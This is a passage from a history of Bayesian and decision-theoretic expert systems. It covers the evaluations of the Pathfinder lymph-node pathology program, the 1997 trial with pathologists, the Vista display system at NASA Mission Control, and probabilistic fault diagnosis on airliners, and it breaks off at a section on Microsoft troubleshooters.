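Pathfinder needed a utility for each combination of true disease and diagnosis, or about 3,600 utilities for about 60 diseases. Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups, each made up of diseases with the same treatment and outlook, which reduced the number to 1,296. The team then calculated more than 80% of these utilities from simpler quantities, such as the harm of an unnecessary operation. Even so, working out the utilities took about 60 hours.

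### Why Pathfinder did not name a diagnosis

Pathfinder could calculate the best diagnosis from probabilities and utilities. Its builders chose not to let it recommend one, because the recommendation could change significantly depending on which patient's utilities it used. They hoped that pathologists would instead report their uncertainty as probabilities, and that the patient and the treating doctors would then decide together.

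Recommendations about what to observe next were much less sensitive to the utilities used. In an informal study, the team replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scale that scored a diagnosis 1 if it was correct about whether the disease was benign or malignant, and 0 otherwise. The program still often recommended similar observations, so the team thought it safe to base these recommendations on one representative person's utilities.

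The published account gives no figures for this study and does not address whether utilities affect when to stop gathering evidence, though they probably do. For the two invented patients described at the start, the same test was worth 11.4 units to one and 19.8 to the other. If it had cost 15 units, only the second patient should have had it, even though it was the best available test for both.

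### The comparison on 53 cases

In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1991), Heckerman and Nathwani compared the network version with the simple-Bayes version. They used 53 consecutive cases from a library of cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so these were probably harder than average. They excluded a case only if the slides were missing or the tissue was not from a lymph node. A community pathologist examined the slides and entered what she saw into both programs. She could follow their recommendations about what to look for and consult a library of more than 4,000 images. She had recently trained under Nathwani and knew most of the program's terms, so she was probably better at this task than a typical user.

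Nathwani saw her list of findings and the probabilities from both versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. He rated each set of probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his own beliefs. The researchers also asked him for his own probabilities, based on her list alone, and treated these as the gold standard.

They then calculated the inferential loss, which is the harm a patient would suffer because the program's probabilities led to a worse diagnosis than the gold standard did. They found the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under each set of probabilities, and compared the two diagnoses using the gold-standard probabilities P(D):

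Inferential loss = Σ P(D) × u(gold-standard diagnosis, D) − Σ P(D) × u(program's diagnosis, D)

Inferential loss counts only errors that change the decision. In the invented case from the start, the gold standard might be a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. The expected loss is then 30 for a diagnosis of mononucleosis and 18 for Hodgkin's disease, so Hodgkin's disease is the better diagnosis. A program that puts the chance at 5%, below the 6.25% threshold, would choose mononucleosis, and its inferential loss is 30 − 18 = 12. A program that puts the chance at 60% is much further from the gold standard, but its inferential loss is zero because it chooses Hodgkin's disease.

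| | Simple-Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis agreed with the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average inferential loss | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1,684 | 104 |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference in loss was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08).

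At $20 per micromort, the reduction of 324 micromorts is worth $6,480, which Heckerman and Nathwani round to about $6,000 per case. They valued their combined time at $400 an hour, so 40 extra hours cost $16,000, and the network would pay for itself after three cases.

That average depends heavily on one patient. The simple-Bayes version's entire loss came from six of the 53 cases. Because the average was 340 micromorts and the standard deviation was 1,684, the worst case must account for at least 47% of the total. Without it, the benefit of the network would be at most a little over half as large. The network would still be worth building, and this would also be true if each micromort were valued much lower. At $5 per micromort, the benefit would be roughly $1,600 per case, enough to pay for the extra hours after about ten patients. The larger uncertainty is whether a new set of 53 cases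 would show a similar difference.

The dollar figure also depends on the assumption that pathologists would always adopt the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, which Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledge is unrealistic. Pathfinder did not even display that diagnosis, so the figure measures the value of advice that the program did not give.

### Where the improvement came from

The researchers also examined every case in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. The network version did better in twelve of these and worse in three. It was designed to stop findings that depend on each other from counting twice, but the pathologist had reported such findings in only three of the twelve cases where it did better.

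More often, the network had helped Nathwani give better estimates. In five cases, his estimates improved because he was asked about a finding in a more specific situation. For example, to estimate the colour of the large lymphoid cells in a disease, he once had to average over several types of cell in his head. With the network, he gave an estimate for each type and the program did the averaging. Partitions contributed to the improvement in four cases.

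In one case, the gain came from splitting necrotizing lymphadenitis into two subtypes. One always involves dead cells, and sometimes large numbers of plasma cells. The other may lack dead cells but never has many plasma cells. A node with many plasma cells and no dead cells therefore fits neither subtype. A program that treats them as a single disease wrongly keeps it on the list, because each finding is possible separately.

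Two of the improvements came from what Nathwani had learned since he supplied the earlier probabilities, not from the new method. He had learned more partly because he had seen, in a previous test, clusters of cells in diseases where he had said they never occurred. The older version had an advantage too, because the team had tried it out on more than 300 imagined cases and the new one on only about 70. In one of the three cases where the network did worse, the cause was a mistake in keeping its probabilities consistent, a risk that grows with the size of a model.

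### The claim to match the expert

Heckerman and Nathwani also concluded that the network version was "at least as good as" its expert. They cited its average loss of only 16 micromorts, compared with zero for Nathwani, whose loss was zero by definition because he had set the gold standard. If there was no real difference between the two, a statistical test gave a 12.5% chance of seeing a difference at least that large. They added that the result was more impressive because their design could never show the program doing better than Nathwani.

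The test is much weaker than this suggests. It estimates how often a gap of 16 micromorts would appear if someone shuffled the losses at random between the program and the expert. All but three of the losses were zero, so the gap can be that large only if all three fall on the program's side. This happens about one time in eight (12.5%), no matter how harmful the three errors were. The difference could have been significant only if the program had disagreed with Nathwani in at least five cases. The result is compatible with equal performance, but one would also expect it if the program were somewhat worse.

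Like the 1988 comparison, the study measured the program's agreement with Nathwani. He had supplied the probabilities, the utilities and the gold standard, so if the program was right and he was wrong, the study would count that as the program's error. MYCIN's evaluators had at least used judges from other institutions, and at Leeds an operation often revealed the true diagnosis.

The researchers had considered using the true disease as the standard, but this made the two versions hard to compare. When specialists entered the findings, they tended to recognise the disease immediately and then list features that confirmed it, so both versions did well. When a non-specialist entered them, she missed or misread some features. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis, these errors were large enough to hide the difference between the versions completely.

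Judging both versions of the program against Nathwani's assessment of the same list was a sensible way to compare two methods of combining evidence, because all three started from identical findings. But the comparison could not detect errors in examining the slide. If the pathologist overlooked an important cell, Nathwani's probabilities would reflect the omission just as the program's did, and a wrong diagnosis could count as correct. Nathwani also worked without the slide, which he would normally use to make a diagnosis. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the program drew nearly the same conclusions as its expert from another person's description of the tissue.

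The errors excluded from the study may matter as much to a community pathologist as those it measured. The first published trial of how well pathologists diagnosed with the program's help appeared in 1997.

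## Pathfinder in the hands of practising pathologists, 1988–1997

Pathfinder's builders rewrote the program for MS-DOS computers, and in 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in North America as Intellipath, nine years before anyone published a trial of whether it helped pathologists. This first commercial version did not yet have the Bayesian network, which the team added around 1992 to create Pathfinder II. The team planned to test Pathfinder II on practising pathologists.

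### Intellipath

Intellipath came with a videodisc, an optical disc that held thousands of reference photographs. It also included text on the diseases and features, literature references and a tool that wrote reports. Pathologists often miss or misread features, a problem that better calculation could not fix. The images addressed it by letting a user who was unsure what a feature looked like call up typical and atypical examples. In *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues (1990) described a workstation for learning and teaching as well as diagnosis, and expected such systems to set a new standard in pathology practice.

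The builders had designed the software so that they could replace the medical content and keep the rest. By 1992 there were editions for breast, bone, larynx, skin, small intestine, stomach, thymus and bladder, and for loose cells from the lung and thyroid. Heckerman and colleagues called the product a commercial success and reported about 200 users. That is a modest number after four years of sales through a national society, and it does not measure how often users consulted the program about a patient. Some probably bought it mainly to study or teach. The society also sold it to trainees, and Stanford University's *Commercial system*, a tutorial slide, lists features including a mode for building lectures and explanations of correct and incorrect decisions.

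The range kept growing for a time. Stanford University's *Pathfinder*, a slide from the same tutorial, gives the number of tissue types as about 20 and names the publisher Chapman & Hall as a second commercial outlet. It is unclear when the product went off the market. The lymph-node model outlived the product as research data, because Heckerman contributed versions of it to a collection of Bayesian networks that Hebrew University put online.

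### The trial of 1997

The US National Cancer Institute paid for the trial. According to the summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team planned a randomised trial with general pathologists at several centres, and a separate study of their attitudes to computer advice. Heckerman and colleagues wanted to measure how much the program improved pathologists' recognition of features and, separately, how much it improved their combination of evidence. They also wanted to know whether pathologists could tell when they needed help, which matters for any program that users must choose to open.

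Nathwani et al. (1997) reported the results in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*. Two experts had agreed on a diagnosis for each of 30 biopsies. Nineteen pathologists examined one slide from each biopsy, stained with the two standard dyes. After some training, ten read the first 15 slides with Pathfinder and nine read the same slides in their usual way. The groups then swapped methods, trained again and read the other 15.

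| | First 15 slides | Other 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pathologists | 35% correct with Pathfinder | 37% correct without it |
| Nine pathologists | 27% correct without Pathfinder | 44% correct with it |

Over both tests, the pathologists were right 40% of the time with the program and 32% without it (p = 0.02). The 1992 evaluation had not directly measured how accurate pathologists were when they used the program.

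The second group's rise of 17 points overstates the program's effect, and the first group's rise of 2 points obscures it, because by the second test both groups had more practice and training and were reading different slides. Suppose these changes raised everyone's score by t points, and the program adds b points for whoever is using it. Then t + b = 17 and t − b = 2, so b is 7.5 and t is 9.5. On this estimate, the program added about one correct slide in fifteen, and more than half of the second group's improvement would have happened without it.

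The 9.5 points could come from learning or from an easier second set of slides. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having half of each group read the two sets in the opposite order.

The estimate also assumes that the program's benefit to the first group ended when they stopped using it. But pathologists who have worked through fifteen cases with Pathfinder suggesting what to look for may keep looking for those things afterwards. If they do, the true benefit exceeds 7.5 points by half of whatever benefit they retained. Something similar may have happened in the English study in which doctors who practised on a teaching package did at least as well as those who got the computer's advice on each patient.

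The first test avoids this problem because neither group had yet switched methods. The difference on that test was 8 points, close to the estimate, but it is weak evidence on its own. With only 150 answers from one group and 135 from the other, a gap of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten. It could also arise if the ten pathologists in one group were slightly better than the nine in the other.

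The trial also tested several features together. Pathfinder calculated probabilities, suggested what to look for next and made users describe a slide in defined terms, and the planned version included the videodisc. Any of these could have produced the extra correct answers, just as the structured form accounted for part of the improvement in the Leeds studies. The value of the videodisc images in particular is uncertain. Two groups of six pathologists classified ovarian tumours better with books than with a computerised encyclopedia.

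### Six wrong answers in ten

Even with Pathfinder, the pathologists got 60% of the slides wrong, partly because the task was hard. In practice, pathologists can often use immunological tests and the patient's history as well as a routinely stained slide. The unaided score of 32% is also consistent with the earlier review in which specialists often changed general pathologists' diagnoses of lymphoma.

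The percentage of correct diagnoses does not measure how much harm the wrong ones would have done. Many lymph-node diseases share the same treatment and outlook, so confusing two that do would make little difference to the patient. A pathologist could be wrong on most slides and still send most patients to the right treatment. The program might also have corrected only harmless confusions and left the dangerous ones. Heckerman and Nathwani had intended to compare pathologists with and without the program by inferential loss, the measure from the 1992 evaluation that counts only errors that change the best decision. That measure would have been a better guide to the program's value than the percentages.

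### What the pathologist sees and enters

Pathfinder's best diagnosis had agreed with the standard in 94% of cases in the 1992 evaluation, but that figure and the 1997 figure of 40% measure different things. The 1992 standard was based on the same list of features that the program received, so anything the pathologist had overlooked did not count against the program. In 1997 the standard was the experts' diagnosis of the biopsy itself, so mistakes at the microscope could lower the agreement. The 1992 evaluation also had only one user, who had recently trained under Nathwani.

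In the trial, the program was also much better than the pathologists at drawing a logical diagnosis from a given set of features (p < 0.0001). Nathwani led the trial and had supplied the program's probabilities from his own judgement, so the comparison may have favoured Pathfinder if his views helped to define what was logical. The result still fits the earlier finding that, given a written description, the program reasoned almost exactly as he did.

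If the program combined the evidence well but its users still misdiagnosed most slides, the most likely explanation is that they often gave it the wrong evidence. They may also have rejected some correct advice. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to record both the program's leading diagnosis and the pathologist's final answer for each slide.

Suppose that the test in the invented case of mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease is a feature that the pathologist has to recognise under the microscope. The feature is present in 90% of Hodgkin's cases and 20% of mononucleosis cases, so its presence raises the probability of Hodgkin's disease from 10% to 33%. A less practised pathologist misreads the feature one time in four, whether or not it is present. She therefore reports it in 70% of Hodgkin's cases (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) and 35% of mononucleosis cases (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 ×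 0.25). The likelihood ratio of her report is 2 instead of 4.5, so the probability of Hodgkin's disease should rise only to 18%, but a program that assumes her report is correct still gives 33%.

The value of looking for the feature falls even more. If she diagnoses Hodgkin's disease when she reports the feature and mononucleosis when she does not, the expected loss is:

0.9 × 0.35 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 300 = 15.3

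The figure was 18 without the observation. The observation is therefore worth 2.7 units to her patient, but it would be worth 11.4 if she never misread it. If the time and expense of looking amount to 5 units, the program would recommend an observation that is not worth making.

A program can allow for misread features if its probabilities describe what users report rather than what is on the slide. The Pathfinder team knew about the problem early on, and *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System*, by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, described techniques for managing inaccurate data. But the right correction depends on the user, because probabilities adjusted for a pathologist who misreads a quarter of the features would make the program too cautious for a specialist.

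Pathfinder could detect when a pathologist reported a combination of features that does not occur in any disease. Unless the program's list or its probabilities are wrong, the pathologist must have misread something and has a useful reason to look at the slide again. Such cases ended in a diagnosis of "atypical proliferation", and they became much rarer after pathologists had used Pathfinder (p < 0.0001). Nathwani's team considered this screening one of the program's two main strengths.

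The check cannot catch a misreading that fits another disease. The program then gives a confident diagnosis based on a wrong description of the tissue, and nothing on the screen looks odd. People run a similar risk when they ask a language model about their symptoms and leave out an important one.

### A rival program

In 1995, two years before the trial appeared, Doyen Nguyen, Larry Diamond and three colleagues published a less favourable test of Intellipath. Three pathologists used its Kiel edition, which shares its name with a classification of lymphomas, and a program called "Professor Amadeus" on the same 57 lymph-node biopsies. Professor Amadeus used categorical reasoning, in which a finding either fits a diagnosis or does not, instead of calculating probabilities. It compared each case with diagnostic patterns that its builders had defined.

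Intellipath was right in 36 to 41 of the 57 biopsies (63.2% to 71.9%), depending on how experienced the pathologist was, and Professor Amadeus was right in 53 to 55 (93% to 96.5%). The difference of at least 12 cases is too large to attribute to chance.

The evaluators, Nguyen and Diamond, had almost certainly built the winning system, as they had published a decision-support system for lymph-node pathology with two co-authors the year before. Developers tend to get better results from their own tools than outsiders do, as in the studies of abdominal pain. They know which terms their program expects and may have refined its patterns on similar cases. But Nguyen and Diamond also knew Intellipath's parent program, Pathfinder, well. Nguyen was the pathologist who entered the features in its 1992 evaluation, and Diamond assisted with it.

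They gave three reasons why Professor Amadeus won: its "multiparameter" approach was more effective, its knowledge base had fewer errors, and it handled the findings that users entered better. Errors in a knowledge base are not evidence against using probability, since a Bayesian program with corrected numbers would not have them. "Multiparameter" probably refers to combining the microscopic picture with other kinds of evidence, such as immunological tests. If Professor Amadeus made more use of such evidence, it might have won with any sensible method of reasoning.

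On the same biopsies, Intellipath's score varied by five cases depending on which pathologist used it, while its rival's varied by only two. A program that depends less on its user's skill at reading slides has a real advantage in a general hospital, even if its reasoning is cruder. But with only three pathologists, the difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

### Whether diagnosis is a decision

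In the same year, Diamond, Mishka, Seal and Nguyen made a more general case against programs like Pathfinder in *Are normative expert systems appropriate for diagnostic pathology?* They argued that diagnosis means solving a problem, not making a decision. In their view, the patient has one particular disease, the pathologist's job is to work out which, and probabilities become useful later, when a doctor has to choose between treatments with uncertain results. They also wrote that Bayesian programs typically put the correct diagnosis first only 60% to 70% of the time, and thought one reason was that these programs do not represent and use knowledge as an expert does.

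The range of 60% to 70% fairly describes several results, including those of the Leeds program in the eight English hospitals and Intellipath on the 57 biopsies. But it leaves out the Leeds program's much higher score in Leeds, and a percentage means little without knowing how doctors did on comparable patients. In the English hospitals, before they began using the program, the first doctor to see the patient had been right less than half the time. The range also doesn't establish that differences in reasoning caused the errors, because wrong findings and unrepresentative probabilities lower accuracy too.

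Psychologists had found that physicians often form a list of possible diseases from a few striking findings, look for evidence that would narrow it, and repeat the process. Pathfinder followed the same steps and differed only in calculating the probabilities and the value of each observation.

Pathfinder deliberately departed from people's unaided reasoning about uncertainty because Heckerman and colleagues thought that such reasoning contains real mistakes. They cite an argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose a patient has either mononucleosis or Hodgkin's disease, but not both, and a pathologist is 60% sure of each. He should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the disease is mononucleosis, and $60 for a similar ticket on Hodgkin's disease. The two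 tickets cost him $120, but he will collect only $100 whichever disease the patient has. Heckerman and colleagues also point out that physicians often forget to consider how common a disease is, an error that a program with explicit prior probabilities avoids.

This argument shows that beliefs should be consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be false. A program that starts from a misread slide will draw coherent but wrong conclusions. In lymph-node pathology this weakens the case for the normative approach, because specialists largely agree and often recognise a disease at a glance. If they are usually right, a program that reproduces their patterns will copy few errors, and the strongest reason for preferring probability matters less than in a field where experts reason badly.

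The claim that diagnosis involves no decisions is harder to defend, because a pathologist has to decide whether another stain is worth the delay, when to stop looking and whether to send the slide to a specialist. Each choice depends on how uncertain the diagnosis is and how harmful a mistake would be. Pathfinder used its utilities only for such choices and left the diagnosis to its user. Even a pathologist who sees diagnosis as problem-solving sometimes finds that a slide fits two diseases equally well, and a program that can only match patterns has no principled way to determine which is more likely.

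The test on 57 biopsies compared two finished products with different contents, so it cannot show whether patterns or probabilities are the better way to reason about a lymph node. A direct test would give both programs the same medical knowledge and findings, and have people who built neither program score the results. Heckerman's 1988 comparison met the first two conditions for three ways of combining evidence, but he scored it against his own expert.

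## Vista at NASA Mission Control, 1991–1995

A flight controller who suspects an engine fault has to decide what to do within seconds. In 1991, Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's builders, and colleagues at the Rockwell Science Center in Palo Alto started a project called Vista with Matthew Barry, a propulsion specialist at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. Vista's programs diagnosed faults in the Space Shuttle's engines from live data and recommended responses. They also adjusted how much data appeared on the controller's screen, because too much is hard to read when time is short.

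### The propulsion controllers' task

*Conceptual Inquiry of the Space Shuttle and International Space Station* describes Mission Control as a room of experts on separate parts of the spacecraft, under one flight director who is responsible for the mission. The propulsion experts watched the two large engines that the Shuttle fired to enter and leave orbit, and three banks of small thrusters for steering and finer movements. They worked from telemetry, the readings of pressure, temperature, voltage and other measurements that the Shuttle sent to the ground.

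If a reading looked wrong during a burn (a firing of the engines), the controller had to decide whether to continue, stop or switch to a backup arrangement. Horvitz and Barry (1995) explain in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* that continuing with a real fault could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere. After a propellant failure, the risk of an explosion could change within five seconds.

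The controllers' main screen was crowded, and they had to call up separate tables of numbers to see trends. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues write in *Vista Goes Online* that an experienced controller could diagnose most faults without much trouble if the sensors were working. Diagnosis was hard when an earlier failure had disabled many of the main sensors, which they say happened often.

### Modelling sensors that fail

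Vista used a Bayesian network for each of the two large engines. Each network had separate nodes for a component's true state, its sensor's reading and the possible failure of that sensor. The reading from each of the helium tank's two independent pressure sensors, for example, depended on the true pressure and on whether that sensor was working. The networks could also use signs that a sensor was failing, such as a reading that swung up and down regularly, or one that rose when the quantity it measured could only fall.

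In an invented example, a helium leak has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and always makes both sensors read low. Each sensor also reads low by mistake 1% of the time. If one sensor reads low and the other has already failed, the probability of a leak is 9%. If both are in service and both read low, it is 91%. If one reads low and the other reads normal, there is no leak. A program that treated every reading as correct would report a leak after the first low reading.

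Such errors are easier to model for sensors than for pathologists who misread slides, because a sensor's errors do not depend on which controller is on duty.

As telemetry arrived, the program sorted each reading into a category such as low, normal or high, and recalculated the probabilities whenever a reading changed category. Barry and the team surveyed all the flight controllers responsible for these burns to get the prior probabilities and the utilities. Their numbers therefore depended less on one person than Pathfinder's did, although a survey cannot correct a mistake that all the controllers share.

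### The cost of delay

To represent time pressure, Horvitz and Barry made utility depend on the action A, the true state of the system H and the delay t before anyone acts. The expected utility of an action, given the evidence E, is then:

EU(A, t) = Σ P(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

Vista's developers asked experts how the probability of ending the mission early, or of losing the Shuttle, changed with the fault, the action and how long the fault lasted. The method came from emergency medicine. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013; first presented in 1991) describes asking a decision-maker for the probability of death if treatment starts now and if it starts later. The difference is the risk added by waiting, which can be stated in micromorts per second. Horvitz (2013) points out in *Time-Critical Action* that experts can then estimate directly how much worse the outcome becomes,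 without having to describe how a condition develops from moment to moment.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) describes the first prototype, which showed two lists of faults side by side, one ranked by probability and the other by probability multiplied by the cost of delay. In an invented example, a faulty sensor has a probability of 60% and a delay cost of 1 unit per second, while a failing engine has a probability of 10% and a delay cost of 20 units per second. The sensor comes first on the first list, but the engine comes first on the second because its expected cost is 2 units per second, compared with 0.6 for the sensor.

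Vista-II, the version built for Mission Control, used a cruder model to make recommendations. Barry and colleagues write that its utilities reflected the "right response" or "gut feeling" of experienced controllers for each fault, and the calculation they describe has no term for elapsed time. The controller selected the context from menus, such as whether the burn was critical, and the program changed the utilities to match. Vista-II therefore recommended roughly what experienced controllers would do if they knew the fault, averaged over the faults still possible. It could help by doing this quickly and consistently, but it provided no independent evidence of which response was best.

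### The value of showing a reading

The ordinary value of information applies to a test whose result nobody knows yet. In Mission Control, the computer already had every reading, and the question was which ones to show. Horvitz and Barry therefore defined the expected value of revealed information (EVRI). Let E be the data on the screen and e the data that might be added:

EVRI = EU(best action given E and e) − EU(best action given E)

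The program works out which action an expert would choose after seeing each set of data, then scores both actions using probabilities based on all the data the computer has. EVRI is zero if the extra data would not change the action. The net version also accounts for the time the controller needs to read each set.

In an invented example, a controller sees an abnormal reading during an engine burn. Either the propellant is failing or a sensor is, and the controller can continue the burn or stop it. Continuing has a loss of 100 if the propellant is failing and 0 if it is not. Stopping has a loss of 40 if the propellant is not failing. If it is failing, stopping has a loss of 5 for each second before the stop, because the engine keeps burning while the controller reads. The main screen takes 2 seconds to read, and the trend data take another 4.

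From the main screen alone, an expert puts the probability of a propellant failure at 20% and continues, since the expected loss is 20 for continuing and 34 for stopping. The trend data would raise the probability to 70%, which is also what the computer calculates from all the data. At 70%, continuing has an expected loss of 70, and stopping would have an expected loss of 12 if reading took no time, so EVRI is 58. After 6 seconds of reading, stopping has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 30 = 33. The net value of showing the trend data is 70 − 33 = 37, so the program should show it.

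Now suppose the probability is 60% from the main screen alone. The expert stops the engine after 2 seconds, with a loss of 19 by the computer's figures. The trend data would only confirm that decision while the engine burned for 4 more seconds, raising the loss to 33. Their net value is 19 − 33 = −14, so the program should leave them off the screen.

These calculations treat the controller as an expert who draws the right conclusion from whatever is visible. For other users, Horvitz and Barry defined the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the best action with the probability that this particular user will take each action:

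EVDI = Σ P(A | E, e) × EU(A, t with e) − Σ P(A | E) × EU(A, t without e)

Suppose a trainee in the first case never stops after seeing only the main screen, but stops 60% of the time after seeing the trend data. In the second case, the trainee stops 30% of the time without the trend data and 80% of the time with them. Both trainees take as long to read as the expert does.

| | Expected loss, main screen only | Expected loss, trend data added | Net value of adding them |
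|---|---|---|---|
| First case, expert | 70 | 33 | 37 |
| First case, trainee | 70 | 47.8 | 22.2 |
| Second case, expert | 19 | 33 | −14 |
| Second case, trainee | 54.7 | 40.4 | 14.3 |

In the second case, the same data distract the expert but help the trainee, so no single screen is best for both.

EVRI can be negative even when reading takes no time, which cannot happen with the ordinary value of information. Suppose the main screen suggests a 20% chance of failure, and one hidden pressure reading would raise it to 60%. A hidden trend graph shows that the pressure sensor is faulty, so the computer, using all the data, estimates a 10% chance. A controller who sees the pressure reading without the graph will stop a burn that should continue, with an expected loss of 36 instead of 10. A program that selects data therefore has to avoid showing a misleading part of the evidence. Checking every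 combination of readings would prevent this but takes too much computing, so Horvitz and Barry suggested evaluating readings singly or in predefined groups.

### What the program has to know about the controller

To calculate EVDI, the program needs a model of what its user believes. Horvitz and Barry asked the controllers' trainers to build such models. The trainers started from the expert network, removed the distinctions and dependencies a trainee would not know, and then revised the probabilities. Horvitz and Barry report that tests confirmed that these models behaved like users at some level of training, but give no figures.

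Predicting a user's action from their beliefs also requires an assumption about how they choose. The team tried assuming that users choose the action with the highest expected utility as they see it, and also tried the more cautious assumption that users are only more likely to choose actions that look better to them. They thought EVRI more suitable for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and EVDI for training. Even EVRI depends on the assumption that the expert reasons as the network does and knows only what is on the screen, but a controller may have just heard about an electrical fault from a colleague.

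The reading times were also uncertain. Horvitz and Barry cite laboratory findings that people can keep only five to nine items in mind, and perhaps two in a distracting setting. These findings make it plausible that a crowded screen slows controllers down, but Horvitz and Barry leave the amount of delay or confusion caused by extra data to future research. In the second invented case, the trend data are worth hiding from the expert only because they take time to read. Horvitz and Barry also offer a rule that avoids the problem by ignoring reading time and showing extra data whenever they would change the best action.

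A more serious risk is a fault missing from the model. Barry and colleagues wrote that the possible faults, and the valid responses to them, were known in advance. If a fault had been left out, the network would divide all the probability among the faults it did contain, as the Leeds program did with patients whose diseases were not on its list. Vista would also use those probabilities to choose which readings to show. A reading that would make an experienced controller suspicious might have an EVRI of zero, because it would not change the choice among the known faults.

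Horvitz and Barry knew about this limitation. They wanted later versions to estimate how reliable their conclusions were and when a person was likely to understand the situation better. Meanwhile, controllers could open any data by hand, and each subsystem's panel stayed in the same place when its size changed. These were sensible precautions, but a controller has to suspect a problem before looking for hidden data, and later cockpit experiments found that people can miss problems that a machine does not flag. The team also used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour without removing the others, which is safer but still draws attention away from readings the program rates as less important.

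### Who made the decision

Vista-II ranked the possible faults by probability and ranked four actions by expected utility: continue, stop, or switch to one of two backup arrangements for an engine or propellant failure. The controller chose the action. Vista's builders had less reason than Pathfinder's to worry about differing utilities, because the controllers all worked for the same organisation and the menus covered the main differences between burns.

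Barry and colleagues nevertheless assumed that the controller would select the action with the highest expected utility. If the controller always did so, the displayed readings would not affect the decision, and the EVRI of any reading would be zero. The readings would still be the controller's only way to notice that the recommendation was wrong. EVRI does not count that benefit, because it treats the computer's probabilities as correct.

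Controllers could set two thresholds. When the probability of a fault passed the display threshold, the program opened the detailed list of diagnoses. When it passed the freeze threshold, shown as 80% in the published example, the program stopped updating its probabilities and recommendations. Barry and colleagues explain that some faults look convincing at first and then seem to turn into something else, so the first diagnosis can be more accurate than later ones. But even if the program's probabilities were accurate, a diagnosis frozen at just over 80% would be wrong almost one time in five, and the program would not use later evidence to correct it.

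### From prototype to service

The first prototype, Vista-I, expanded an engine's panel automatically when the probability that the engine was normal fell too low. Horvitz and colleagues report that the propulsion team at Mission Control reviewed it enthusiastically. Vista-II ran on the centre's Unix workstations and received telemetry directly. Barry and colleagues describe it as undergoing final checks before certification, and Horvitz and Barry say it went into service in 1993. By 1995 the team had a prototype of Vista-III, which used EVRI for highlighting, and expected NASA to certify it within a year.

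Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, writes that Mission Control had used Vista "for several years" and that software developers there were building its ideas into other monitoring programs. His account is probably not independent evidence, because although he did not help build Vista, he cites its builders' paper and the project's page. It is unclear when controllers stopped using the program.

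There is little evidence that Vista worked well. Barry and colleagues say that the model's numbers performed "extremely well during rigorous tests", but they do not report how many faults they tested or how often the program was right. Horvitz and Barry add that experts and trainees were enthusiastic. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether Vista helped controllers make better or faster decisions, or of how often they followed its advice when it was wrong. The Leeds and Pathfinder teams had at least published figures for their programs' accuracy.

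Real faults during critical burns were presumably too rare for ordinary use to settle the question, but simulated burns with planted faults could have settled it. The most informative test would have compared the old screen, a tidier screen without advice, and the full program. The tidier screen would have been needed because a clearer layout alone might have produced much of any improvement, as the paper form did in the studies of abdominal pain.

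Even so, Vista reached routine use, unlike MYCIN. Vista's data arrived automatically on workstations in the control centre, whereas users of MYCIN and the Leeds program had to enter findings by hand. One of its builders also came from the section that would use it. These advantages probably explain Vista's adoption better than its accuracy does, since the published accounts contain little about accuracy.

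### Fault diagnosis on airliners

Airliners use a simpler kind of probabilistic diagnosis. *Learning Bayesian Network Structures to Augment Aircraft Diagnostic Reference Models* (Mack, Biswas and colleagues, 2017) names the Boeing 777's central maintenance system as a widely used example. In such systems, experts list the warning signs that each fault produces. The program eliminates faults that the observed signs rule out and ranks the rest with a calculation much like simple-Bayes. It has no utilities, so it is closer to the Leeds program than to Vista. Because it only advises, its certification rules are less strict than those for flight-control software, and experts can update the list of faults and signs without recertifying the program.

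Mack and colleagues found that such lists are often incomplete. They used five years of data from a regional airline to study three engine shutdowns. With help from a learning algorithm, experts revised the list for a faulty fuel-metering unit, and the program then gave a strong warning about 30 flights before the shutdown. For a broken turbine blade, clear signs appeared 12 flights before. But the experts had made their revisions using data from the same engines and flights, so these results do not show whether the program would catch the next fault or how many false alarms it would raise across a fleet. Investigators traced the third shutdown to a leaking fuel manifold that none of the aircraft's sensors and monitors had detected.

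Full Bayesian networks have been slower to enter service. *Enhanced Fault Isolation and Part Recommendation for Airplane Health Management* (Adhikari, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes how Boeing engineers used one to trace a fault in a cabin-air system to a temperature sensor. They were still studying whether the method could cover whole aircraft. Their other method, which compares a pattern of warnings with past repairs, was already in use on several aircraft models. In a test on over 200,000 fault events from one model, its top five suggestions included the right part 96.9% of the time, though a mechanic might still replace four working parts first. That method needs records of at least three to five similar events, so the engineers intend the network for faults too rare or too new to have enough records.

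## Troubleshooters for printers and office software, 1993–2007

In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built programs to limit the kind of expense a mechanic runs up by replacing four working aircraft parts before the faulty one. The researchers included David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Pathfinder and then, according to a Microsoft profile of Heckerman, opened a medical diagnosis company with a third partner. At Microsoft they used probability and utility to diagnose printing problems, and later to help people who could not get a spreadsheet to do what they wanted.

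### Repairs as tests

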